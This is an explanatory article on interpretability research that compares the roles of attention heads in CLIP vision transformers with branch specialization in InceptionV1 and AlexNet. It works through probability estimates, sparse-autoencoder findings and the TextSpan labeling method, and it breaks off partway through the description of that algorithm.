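# Attention-head roles in CLIP vision transformers compared with branch specialization in InceptionV1

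## What are heads and branches, and what would make their specialization alike?

Attention heads and branches are both units that work in parallel inside neural networks that process images. Transformers, the design used in today's language models and many vision models, have heads, while some older convolutional networks have branches. Researchers have found both heads and branches that mostly handle one kind of visual content, although no one designed them to.

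One head and one branch show the resemblance. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) searched for the text descriptions that account for as much as possible of the variation in each head's output. For one head in the second-to-last layer, the top five were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 whose layers mostly consist of four branches. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that one branch contains all 30 curve-related features in its layer, though it has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons.

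One head seems to specialize in shapes and one branch in curves. It is harder to say whether these are examples of the same phenomenon, because heads and branches are different kinds of components and the two teams measured different quantities.

### Branches in a convolutional network

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one grid of numbers into another using filters, which are small blocks of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the grid, multiplies the numbers under it by the weights, adds up the products and (in InceptionV1) sets negative totals to zero. The result is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers who study the insides of such networks usually call a filter together with its map a neuron. A curve detector, for instance, is a neuron with high values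 wherever there is a curve of a certain orientation. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, with either one neuron or several in combination.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built InceptionV1 mainly out of nine Inception blocks. Each block sends the same input down four paths. One applies 1x1 filters, which combine the numbers at a single position. Two others apply 3x3 and 5x5 filters, which cover neighborhoods of 9 and 25 positions. The last takes the maximum over each neighborhood and then applies 1x1 filters. Large filters take a lot of computation, so the 3x3 and 5x5 paths first use 1x1 filters to reduce how many numbers there are at each position. In the block with the curve detectors, which later researchers call mixed3b, the input has 256 numbers per position. The 5x5 path reduces these to 32 before applying its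 96 large filters, so each filter needs 800 weights instead of 6,400. The 1x1, 3x3 and maximum paths produce 128, 192 and 64 maps. The block then places all 480 maps side by side, and a later layer can combine a result from the 5x5 path with one from the 3x3 path only after this step.

These paths are branches: sequences of layers that temporarily cannot access the information passing through parallel sequences. The order of neurons in an ordinary layer doesn't matter, so a curve detector could equally be neuron 7 or neuron 400. In a branched layer, a neuron's placement matters because its branch determines which earlier neurons it can receive input from. When related features gather in one branch, Voss and colleagues call it branch specialization.

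### Heads in a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network could classify images well without convolutional layers, given enough training data. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 256 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also uses a class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image. Its final state becomes the image representation.

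In the size of model that contains the shape head, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers and the network has 24 layers. A layer contains an attention block, in which tokens exchange information, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each token separately. The attention block has 16 heads. Each head uses its own learned weights to compute three shorter vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then forms

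$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{64}\right), \qquad s = Av.$$

The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the second token's value the first token receives. Softmax turns the match scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. A head's query and key weights therefore determine which patches it draws on, and a separate set of learned weights determines what information it passes on from them. For example, a head might draw mainly on the patches that show a dog and pass on only the dog's color.

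To finish, the attention block joins the outputs of its 16 heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix $U$. This is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results:

$$[s_1; s_2; \dots; s_{16}]\,U = s_1U_1 + s_2U_2 + \dots + s_{16}U_{16}.$$

The block then adds this sum to the tokens instead of replacing them, and the MLP block does likewise. The running total is the residual stream. If $Z^{l-1}$ stands for all tokens on entering layer $l$, and one leaves out a normalization step, the layer computes

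$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{Z}^{l}).$$

The final class token is thus its starting value plus everything that 24 attention blocks and 24 MLP blocks have added to it.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained CLIP to link images to text, using 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and a linear map takes each encoder's output into a joint space. Each training batch has 32,768 pairs, which allow more than a billion ways of pairing an image with a text. The training objective rewards a small angle between the vectors of each true pair and a large angle between those of false pairs. After training, the model can classify an image into categories it never saw as labels by comparing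 the image's vector with the vectors of sentences that name the categories. A head's contribution to the class token passes through the image encoder's linear map, so researchers can compare it with sentences too, and the shape labels are based on this comparison.

Radford and colleagues also trained CLIP versions with convolutional image encoders, but the findings about head roles concern the vision transformers. Gandelsman and colleagues studied OpenCLIP models, which learned from LAION-2B, a different dataset from the original CLIP's. InceptionV1 learned without captions, by sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. Its curve detectors were named by people who inspected the neurons and sorted them into families by hand.

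### Five criteria for a match

Five properties would together justify calling head and branch specialization alike: separation, concentration, origin, recurrence and function. Only separation can be checked from the architecture alone, and the rest need evidence from trained networks.

Separation means that the units work in parallel, each computing its output from a shared input without reading the others, until a later step combines them. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, write a branched network as

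$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} v_k(x),$$

where the $M$ subnetworks $v_k$ do not communicate and the network simply adds their outputs. The sum over heads in an attention block has the same outward form, which makes heads look more like Brokman and Gilboa's branches than the paths of an Inception block do. But this holds only within a layer. A head in the last layer reads a residual stream to which the shape head has already added its output, so CLIP's heads taken together are not one set of parallel branches.

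The next criterion, concentration, requires that features of one kind occur in the same unit more often than they would by chance. If a branch has a fraction $p$ of a layer's neurons, the probability that $K$ randomly placed features all land in it is roughly $p^K$. For $p = 1/5$ and $K = 10$, that is about one in ten million.

The opening branch example is about where a kind of feature is found, while the head example is about what a unit contains. All the curve features of mixed3b are in one branch, but they make up less than a third of that branch, which also holds boundary, eye and fur detectors. The shape head's leading labels are all shapes, but they don't show how much information about shape other heads carry. A fair comparison needs both measurements for branches and for heads.

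Concentration also comes in degrees. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, went beyond single neurons by using a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In a later layer, mixed4d, the 5x5 branch has 64 of the 528 neurons but accounted for about 40 to 60 percent of the typical animal-part feature. Bozoukov does not specify whether these percentages are shares of the feature's squared norm or its plain norm. The concentration is strong if they refer to the squared norm, since a feature spread evenly over the layer would have 12 percent of it in that branch, but fairly modest if they refer to the plain norm, since the even share would then be 35 percent.

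To meet the origin criterion, the grouping must have arisen in training without anyone designing it. Szegedy and colleagues chose the number and size of the filters in each path, while training set the weights. That leaves some room for doubt about InceptionV1, because a large filter may simply suit curves better than a small one does. Voss and colleagues raise this objection and answer that in the preceding block, which works at the same scale and has similar features, the 5x5 branch specializes in color and contains no curves. The heads of a layer, by contrast, all have the same shape and start out differing only in their random weights, so the question for them is how units with the same design come to differ. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, present a mathematical model in which the heads pass through an unspecialized phase and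 then align one after another with different signals in the data. They also note that in practice many heads remain redundant.

A division meets the criterion of recurrence if it reappears when the network is retrained or trained on other data. The best-known case among branches is AlexNet, a 2012 network whose first layers have two branches. One branch comes to hold black-and-white edge filters and the other color detectors, and according to Voss and colleagues this happens consistently on retraining and also with a different set of photographs. A comparable test for heads has to match them by content, because swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the output, so head 1 of one trained model need not correspond to head 1 of another. A shape head, for example, has to reappear somewhere in the new model, preferably at a similar depth.

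Finally, function concerns whether removing a unit damages the ability its label names. A common way to remove a unit is mean-ablation, which replaces the unit's output with its average over many images so that it no longer carries information about the particular image. The researcher then measures what the model gets wrong. Without the shape head, CLIP should do worse at telling shapes apart but about as well as before at telling colors apart, so a drop in overall accuracy would not be enough. Voss and colleagues argue from visualizations of neurons and from the weights between them, and report no experiment of this kind on branches.

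### Why the comparison matters, and who has tested it

If heads and branches meet the same criteria, we can use findings about one to make predictions about the other. Voss and colleagues saw the clearest specialization in branches that make up a small part of their layer. By the same reasoning, a transformer with many small heads should show sharper roles than one with a few large heads. Voss and colleagues also found a division between color and black-and-white in the weights of layers without branches, which suggested to them that branching brings out a structure that would exist anyway. If the same is true of heads, their roles depend more on images than on attention.

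Using "specialization" for both heads and branches is misleading if the two don't match. Someone who takes the shape head to be like the curve branch will assume that it holds all of CLIP's information about shape, and may expect to delete that information by deleting the head. The word already has several meanings in work on transformers alone. *AttentionViz* (2023) describes two heads whose attention patterns resemble color and colorless vision, which is at least reminiscent of AlexNet's two branches. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses the word for heads that give most weight to foreground objects and others that favor the background. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) uses it both for heads that capture different content and, after a change to the training objective, for heads that concentrate on different regions of the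 picture. All three papers start from attention patterns, which show which patches a head draws on, whereas CLIP's text labels describe what a head adds to the representation.

Repeated literature searches, the latest in 2026, found no study that directly compares heads with branches. Even the behavior and meaning of individual heads are still underexplored, according to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026).

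The closest claim comes from Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* that convolutional networks and vision transformers learn in the same way. In a small transformer with seven layers of four heads, trained on the 100 object categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset, they measured which categories each single output number of a layer helps to recognize. They credited a category to a head if it turned up there at least twice as often as in any other head. In the last layer, 74 of the 100 categories met this test, split 23, 15, 15 and 21 among the four heads. The split also followed the categories' meaning. CIFAR-100 sorts its categories into 20 families of five, and one head had two complete families among its 23 categories, whereas even 25 categories drawn at random would contain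 0.015 complete families on average.

That is good evidence of concentration in heads, at least in the last layers of a small model. It helps little in comparing heads with branches, because the model is not CLIP and its heads divide up object categories instead of properties such as shape or color. Koresh and colleagues do draw a parallel with convolutional networks, but it is between single filters and single output numbers and does not involve branches. Any comparison of heads and branches therefore has to combine separate studies of each, made on different models with different methods.

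## What did researchers find in the branches of AlexNet and InceptionV1?

Most of the evidence on branches comes from *Branch Specialization* (2021), in which Voss and colleagues examined the neurons of several image classifiers. Other researchers have since retrained networks similar to AlexNet and used sparse autoencoders to look for features that single neurons don't reveal. They confirmed that related features gather in branches, but less completely and less regularly than the 2021 counts suggest.

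### Color and black-and-white in AlexNet

AlexNet has two branches because its designers trained it on two graphics processors and divided the filters between them. The branches exchange no information until after the second layer. The first layer has 96 filters, 48 in each branch, and each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in red, green and blue.

The filters in AlexNet's first layer act directly on the image, so researchers can display their weights as small color pictures. AlexNet's designers did this and found that one branch had mostly colorless filters and the other mostly colored ones. Most of the colorless filters are Gabor filters, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that detect edges at a particular angle. The colored filters mostly detect broad patches of color. Both branches have the same input, number of filters and filter size, so the difference must have developed from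 their random starting weights during training.

After the first layer, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, so its weights can't be viewed as a picture. Voss and colleagues therefore used feature visualization, which computes an image that excites a given neuron as strongly as possible. They still found the color division in AlexNet's second layer. The layers after the second also have two branches, but there they saw no overall division, only what looked like dozens of small clusters of neurons, each in one branch. They warn that such clusters could be patterns in noise.

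In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) also found that AlexNet's early layers keep colored and colorless information apart, and that units in its higher layers respond less to color on average. Color may therefore be harder to detect in those layers.

### What InceptionV1's 5x5 branches contain

Specialization is much clearer in InceptionV1, especially in the 5x5 branches of three consecutive blocks. The table shows the branch sizes that Szegedy and colleagues chose and what Voss and colleagues found in the branches after training.

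| Block | Neurons in the 1x1, 3x3, 5x5 and maximum branches | Main content of the 5x5 branch | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 64, 128, 32, 32 | Color, especially black-and-white versus color | 9 of 9 such detectors |
| mixed3b | 128, 192, 96, 64 | Curves and shapes made of curves | 30 of 30 such detectors |
| mixed4a | 192, 208, 48, 64 | Complex shapes and 3D geometry | None |

Black-and-white versus color detectors distinguish color from its absence. One neuron in mixed3a, for example, has large negative weights from color neurons and almost no large positive weights, so it is active where the color neurons are inactive. All nine detectors of this type are in the 5x5 branch, which has only 32 of the block's 256 neurons.

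The 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b include detectors for plain curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. Voss and colleagues note that many of the boundary, eye and fur detectors in the same branch share some parts with the curve detectors, which would make the branch less mixed than a list of its detectors suggests.

Researchers only described mixed4a, without giving counts, because they had sorted InceptionV1's neurons into families only as far as mixed3b. Without a full classification of mixed4a, they couldn't tell how many shape detectors it has or what fraction of them is in the 5x5 branch.

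### How unlikely are the counts?

Suppose that a layer has $N$ neurons, that one branch has $n$ of them, and that $K$ neurons in the layer detect the same kind of thing. If their positions were random, the first of the $K$ would be in the branch with probability $n/N$. The next would have one place fewer to go, both in the branch and in the layer, and so on. The probability that all of them are in the branch is therefore

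$$P = \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{n-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{n-K+1}{N-K+1} = \binom{n}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}.$$

For the color detectors of mixed3a this gives

$$\frac{32}{256}\cdot\frac{31}{255}\cdots\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9},$$

or about one in 400 million. For the curve-related neurons of mixed3b it gives

$$\frac{96}{480}\cdot\frac{95}{479}\cdots\frac{67}{451}\approx 1.7\times10^{-23}.$$

Voss and colleagues state that the probabilities are below 1 in $10^8$ and 1 in $10^{20}$. Both statements are correct, and the probability for curves is almost 600 times smaller than the stated limit.

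The calculation assumes that someone chose the family and the branch before looking, but the team discovered branch specialization while browsing neurons with a tool called Microscope, and then reported striking cases. Multiplying the probability by the number of cases that would have been equally worth reporting corrects for this. If a block had 30 families, there would be 120 ways to pair a family with one of the four branches, and the probability for color would rise to about 3 in 10 million. The curve group needs a larger correction because it merges several families. Thirty families can form about a billion groups, or four billion pairings of a group with a branch, but even then the probability stays below one in ten trillion, so picking the best cases can't explain the curve result.

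The way people sorted the neurons into families is harder to correct for. The researchers who did the sorting called the families ad hoc and some of them categories of convenience, and they spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons. They also considered how each neuron is built from the previous layer. This may have made them more likely to put neurons from the same branch in one family, because those neurons draw on the same small set of inputs. Having people sort the neurons by their responses alone, without knowing the branches, could remove this doubt.

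The formula also treats the 30 neurons as independent draws, which they probably aren't. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for features that occupy a small region of activation space instead of a single direction. They found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold, a smooth shape on which neighboring points represent similar curves. On this view, a detector for upward curves and one for slightly tilted curves read from the same feature, so we should expect to find them together.

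The probability of finding all the curve-related neurons in the 5x5 branch by chance depends heavily on how many of them were placed independently. If they all had to go to the same branch, the probability would be the 5x5 branch's share of the neurons, one in five. If plain curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes were five groups that each moved as a whole, it would be about one in 3,000. The number of independent groups is unknown, because the finding by Fel and colleagues concerns curve detectors and may not extend to circles and spirals. We can safely reject the idea that training scatters individual neurons at random over the branches, but the 30 neurons are much weaker evidence that training sorts features by kind than 30 independent cases would be.

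### Could filter size explain the grouping?

Voss and colleagues acknowledge that the 5x5 branches' large filters could explain their content. They also describe these branches as the smallest, which would make it hard to separate the effect of filter size from the effect of having few neurons. But according to the sizes Szegedy and colleagues published, the 5x5 branch is the smallest in mixed4a, ties with the max-pooling branch in mixed3a, and is larger than the max-pooling branch in mixed3b, where it contains the curve detectors.

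The 5x5 branches also have a narrower input than the 3x3 branches. Before applying its large filters, the 5x5 branch reduces the data to 16 numbers per position in mixed3a and mixed4a and to 32 in mixed3b, whereas the 3x3 branches keep 96 or 128. All the large filters in a branch must work from these few numbers, which favors features that can be built from the same inputs. The narrow input may therefore matter more than the size of the filters or the number of neurons.

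Voss and colleagues contrast the 5x5 branch of mixed3a, which has color features but no curve detectors, with the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, which has curve detectors but no color features. Mixed3a does have curve detectors, so they must be in its branches with smaller filters.

The reply shows that filter size doesn't determine a branch's content by itself, but filter size may still matter, because the best use of a large filter may change from one block to the next. Mixed3b receives curve signals computed by mixed3a, and a filter needs a wide view to join several short curves into a circle or a spiral. One could separate the two influences by training an InceptionV1 whose branches all have the same filter size and checking whether the curves still group together.

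AlexNet's two first-layer branches have the same number of filters, all of the same size, yet they still specialize by color. Specialization can therefore arise without a difference in filter size, but this doesn't explain why the curve features in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are in the 5x5 branch.

### Do the same divisions return after retraining?

Voss and colleagues report that AlexNet's color division consistently returns when the network is retrained. They also found it in other architectures whose first few layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. They don't say how many networks they trained. The evidence for curve specialization is weaker. They have often seen branches that seem to specialize in curves, but they call this anecdotal and have carefully examined only the branch in mixed3b.

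Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, put numbers on the color division. He trained 16 versions of a modified AlexNet whose two branches stay separate through all five convolutional layers. Each version started from different random weights, and some also had a different batch size or learning rate. He scored each first-layer filter with a color index,

$$c = \frac{1-r_{\min}}{2},$$

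where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest of the three correlations between the filter's red, green and blue weights. A colorless filter has the same pattern in all three colors, so its correlations are 1 and its index is 0. A filter with opposite patterns in two of the colors has an index of 1.

The color index differed significantly between the branches in 12 of the 16 networks. In one of these, the branch medians were 0.46 and 0.005. In one of the four exceptions, they were 0.007 and 0.019, so neither branch was a color branch. Tamura also measured how selective filters are for edge angle and how fine a pattern they respond to most strongly, and each of these measures differed between the branches in 10 networks. All three measures differed in eight networks. In each of those, one branch had colored, coarse filters that were only weakly selective for angle, while the other had colorless, finer filters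 that were strongly selective.

The division is therefore common but not guaranteed, and "consistently" is too strong for networks of this design. AlexNet's designers had even reported the division in every run. Differences in architecture and training settings may explain some of the disagreement, but the networks Tamura trained with the same batch size also varied a good deal. A network's accuracy was nearly uncorrelated with the color difference between its branches (correlation 0.03).

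Tamura found a clearer division in the later layers than Voss and colleagues had. He computed the image that most strongly activated each filter and compared the colors of these images between branches. The colors differed in 15 of the 16 networks for the second and third layers, and in all 16 for the fourth and fifth. Even a network with color filters in both branches of its first layer had a color division in later layers. The division was probably clearer partly because his branches exchange no information before the final layers, while those of the original AlexNet exchange it after the second layer. He also used a statistical measure that can detect differences too slight to see by eye.

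Tamura also tried other designs, using one network for each. The color division appeared in two-branch versions of VGG11 and ResNet26, two other convolutional classifiers. In a three-branch AlexNet, one branch specialized in color, one in fine edges and one in coarser edges.

He also looked for evidence of what each branch does by setting its output to zero and measuring how well the network still recognized ImageNet's 398 animate and 602 inanimate categories. In one network, the correct category was among the top five guesses for 52 percent of images with both branches intact, and for 22 or 29 percent with one deleted, depending on the branch. For 27 of the 32 branches, deletion reduced accuracy significantly more for animate categories than for inanimate ones. This difference tended to be larger for branches with more color-selective filters (a correlation of 0.59). Replacing a branch's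 output with its average value instead of zero gave almost the same pattern.

So the network depends on different branches for different abilities. But the label "color" doesn't refer to recognizing animals, so this difference doesn't establish whether color branches meet the criterion of function.

### A color division without branches

The same division may keep appearing because it also exists in networks without branches, as Voss and colleagues suspected. If so, color neurons in the first layer should connect mainly to one group of neurons in the second layer, and black-and-white neurons mainly to another. In a branched network, each group could then end up in its own branch, perhaps helped by a feedback loop during training.

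They tested this on versions of InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. The weights between these layers form a matrix $W$ that records how strongly each first-layer neuron connects to each second-layer neuron. Voss and colleagues took absolute values, so that strong inhibition counts as much as strong excitation, and applied singular value decomposition. This method writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

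$$|W| = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots,$$

in order of importance. Each pattern gives every first-layer neuron a score in $u$ and every second-layer neuron a score in $v$, and $\sigma$ measures the pattern's strength. First-layer neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same second-layer neurons.

Suppose, for example, that each layer has two color neurons and two black-and-white ones, with connections of strength 3 within a kind and 1 between kinds. If color neurons have a score $s$ of 1 and the others a score of −1, the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

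$$|W|_{ij} = 2 + s_is_j.$$

The 2 is the average strength, and $s_is_j$ is the division into kinds. Analysts often subtract the average first so that only the division remains. Voss and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but they also call the analysis PCA, a closely related method that normally includes this step.

In InceptionV1, the most important division was between color and black-and-white neurons, and the next seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. Both divisions also appeared in an InceptionV1 trained on Places. The team therefore predicted that a first layer with more than two branches would divide by fineness as well as color. They built a small network with four branches and found a fine black-and-white branch, a medium and mostly black-and-white branch, a medium color branch and a coarse color branch. Tamura's three-branch network is consistent with this, as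 it has a color branch and two edge branches of different fineness.

This is good evidence that some color division arises even without branches. We don't know how sharp that division is, because Voss and colleagues don't report the strengths $\sigma$. The leading pattern could account for most of the variation in the connections or for only slightly more than the next pattern. They also analyzed only the first two layers, so we don't know whether the curve detectors of mixed3b would form their own group in a network without branches.

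### Features spread over several branches

The InceptionV1 counts are all of neurons, which is a problem if a feature doesn't correspond to one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. That combination can include neurons from several branches, in which case counting neurons can't show where the feature is.

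Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for these combinations with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind approximates the activations $x$ at one position of an image as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that represents feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, with dictionaries of two to eight times as many features as there were neurons.

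Sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors that nobody had found among the neurons. None of the known curve neurons responds strongly to certain orientations, and the new features cover several of these. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and one for the double curve. The double-curve feature weakened when Gorton trained with a stronger penalty on active features, so it may be partly an artifact of the method. Voss and colleagues included double curves among the 30 curve-related neurons they counted, so at least one of those neurons is probably a mixture of simpler features.

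Gorton first trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only the 5x5 branch to save computation, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filters suited it best. She later trained one on the whole block and found that features cross branches much more than she had expected. Excluding negative weights, the share of each feature in the 5x5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80 percent, and many features were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were disproportionately common among the features most concentrated in that branch.

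This supports Voss and colleagues on which features gather in the 5x5 branch, but not on how completely they do so. All 30 curve-related neurons are in that branch, but even the most concentrated feature Gorton found had only about 80 percent of its weight there. That is still far more than the branch's 20 percent share of the neurons. In early tests on later blocks, mixed4e looked similar to mixed3b, but only a small fraction of features in mixed5b were highly concentrated in the 5x5 branch.

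Bozoukov took up the blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often end up with many dead features, which almost never become active, and this would make a search for specialized branches difficult. He therefore used a $k$-sparse autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ strongest features at each position and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right), \qquad x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

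Here $z$ contains the feature strengths and $x'$ is the reconstruction of $x$. He set $k$ to 32 and made the dictionary 16 times as large as the layer, which gives 8,448 features for the 528 neurons of mixed4d. To prevent dead features, he used the same weights for encoding and decoding. He trained each autoencoder on about a billion sets of activations from all branches of its block, so it could find features that span more than one branch.

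The 5x5 branch of mixed4a favors complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In the next four blocks, the 5x5 branches mostly have animal features. In mixed4b, these features respond to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or standing on the right side of the picture. Mixed4c has both pose-specific and general animal features, and mixed4d and mixed4e have features for particular species, especially types of dog. Color features in mixed4d are largely in the 1x1 branch.

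These are examples, and Bozoukov states that he has no full classification of the features, so it is unclear how much more common animal features are in the 5x5 branches than elsewhere. They should be common throughout this network, since about 40 percent of ImageNet's categories are animate by Tamura's count. Bozoukov's sampling probably makes them even more common in his data, because he used only the ten positions with the strongest activations in each image to avoid using computation on backgrounds.

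Bozoukov also argues that similar features appear in branches with the same filter size from one block to the next. He traced one chain by removing the activations most related to a feature and checking what changed most in the following block. The chain led from animals facing left or right in mixed4b, through an animal feature in mixed4c, to white fluffy fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Every feature in the chain had its largest share in a 5x5 branch, but for the mixed4c feature that share was only about 40 percent of its "total norm". If he means the plain norm, a feature spread evenly across all channels would have a share of 35 percent in that branch.

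Color doesn't follow the rule. Color features dominate the 5x5 branch in mixed3a, are absent from the 5x5 branch in mixed3b and are mostly in the 1x1 branch in mixed4d. At least for color, then, filter size can't determine where features gather, because the branch changes with depth.

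## How does text-based decomposition label CLIP's heads?

Whereas people named InceptionV1's neurons by inspecting them, Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm to describe CLIP's heads. They first wrote the image representation as a sum with a separate term for each head, then searched a list of sentences for those that best describe how each head's term varies across images.

### The image representation as a sum

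CLIP multiplies the final class token by a matrix $P$, which turns its 1,024 numbers into the 768 numbers of the joint space. That token is itself a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up afterwards. The representation of an image $I$ is therefore

$$M(I) = P\,z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{24} P\left[\mathrm{Attention}^l(Z^{l-1})\right]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{24} P\left[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\right]_{cls}.$$

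Here $z_0^0$ is the starting value of the class token, and the subscript $cls$ selects only the part added to the class token. The starting value is the same for every image, so any difference between two images must come from the other 48 terms.

The attention terms divide further. In head $h$ of layer $l$, the class token gives each token $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$. The head multiplies that token by a matrix $W^{l,h}$, which combines the head's value weights with its slice of the output matrix $U$. The contribution of one token through one head is therefore

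$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}.$$

With 24 layers, 16 heads and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), the attention part of the representation consists of 98,688 such vectors. Adding them up over the tokens gives the contribution of a head:

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{256} c_{i,l,h}.$$

This is the head's direct effect. If a later layer uses the head's output, the result counts as part of that layer's contribution.

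Each contribution is a vector in the joint space, so we can compute its dot product with the vector of any sentence. The dot products of all the terms add up to the dot product of the whole image representation with the sentence. If an image matches "a photo of a dog" well, we can therefore calculate how much of the match came from each head.

Adding up each patch's vectors over all the heads also shows which parts of the picture produced the match. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on 4,276 ImageNet images in which people had outlined the main object. They marked the patches that contributed most to the match with a sentence naming the object, and correctly classified 75.2 percent of the pixels as object or background. The best of six other methods for explaining a model's output reached 70.3 percent. So the decomposition assigns contributions to sensible places in the image, although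 this test doesn't involve the labels of individual heads.

The formulas so far leave out a normalization step that many versions of CLIP apply to the final class token before multiplying it by $P$. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by learned weights $\gamma$ and adds learned constants $\beta$. In rearranged form,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,x - \left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right),$$

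where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The difficulty is that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on the whole token, so the step doesn't simply split into one part per head. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on an image, record the two values and then treat them as fixed. They make the factor in front of $x$ part of $P$ and divide the expression in parentheses equally among the 98,688 vectors.

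The parts then add up exactly to the representation of that image. But the size of a head's contribution depends on $\sigma$, and therefore on everything else the model has added to the token. The equal division is also somewhat arbitrary, and *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by subtracting each head's own mean, which works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The difference is probably unimportant for the labels, since each head gets only 1/384 of the divided expression.

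### Why only the last four attention layers have labels

Only some terms in the final sum matter for the final representation. To find them, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet's validation images (mean-ablation) and measured how well CLIP still classified those images. Later layers still received the original outputs, so the experiment measured only direct effects.

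Replacing all the MLP terms with their averages at once made little difference. Accuracy fell from 75.25 to 74.12 percent in ViT-L, the model with the shape head, from 70.22 to 67.04 percent in the smaller ViT-B, and from 77.95 to 76.30 percent in the larger ViT-H. Attention terms were then replaced in the same way, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. Accuracy barely changed as long as the last four layers remained intact, but fell steeply once their terms were replaced too.

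The team therefore labeled only the 64 heads in the last four layers, out of the model's 384. This is reasonable for explaining how CLIP recognizes objects, but sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories doesn't require all the information in the representation. For example, an early layer could contribute information about lighting or image quality without changing ImageNet accuracy much.

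The restriction also affects the comparison with branches. The best evidence of branch specialization comes from the first layers of AlexNet and the early blocks of InceptionV1, whereas the text labels describe heads in the last sixth of a transformer. If an early CLIP head detected curves and only later layers used its output, it would have almost no direct effect and would get no label. So CLIP may have a curve head even though none of the labeled heads is one.

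### How TextSpan chooses descriptions

For each head, Gandelsman and colleagues collected the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ to the representations of $K$ images. They wanted a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $m$ texts that explains as much of the variation between these vectors as possible:

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\mathrm{avg}})\right\rVert^2.$$

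Here $c_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the head's average contribution, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that is a weighted sum of the chosen text vectors.

Principal component analysis solves a similar problem exactly, but the directions it finds have no names. No formula gives the best set of texts from a fixed list, and trying every set is impossible: a list of 3,498 texts contains about $10^{130}$ different sets of 60. The team's algorithm, TextSpan, therefore chooses one text at a time:

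1. Project every text vector onto the space that the head's outputs span, which removes anything the head can't produce.
2. Take the dot product of each text with each of the head's outputs, and compute the variance of these numbers over the images.
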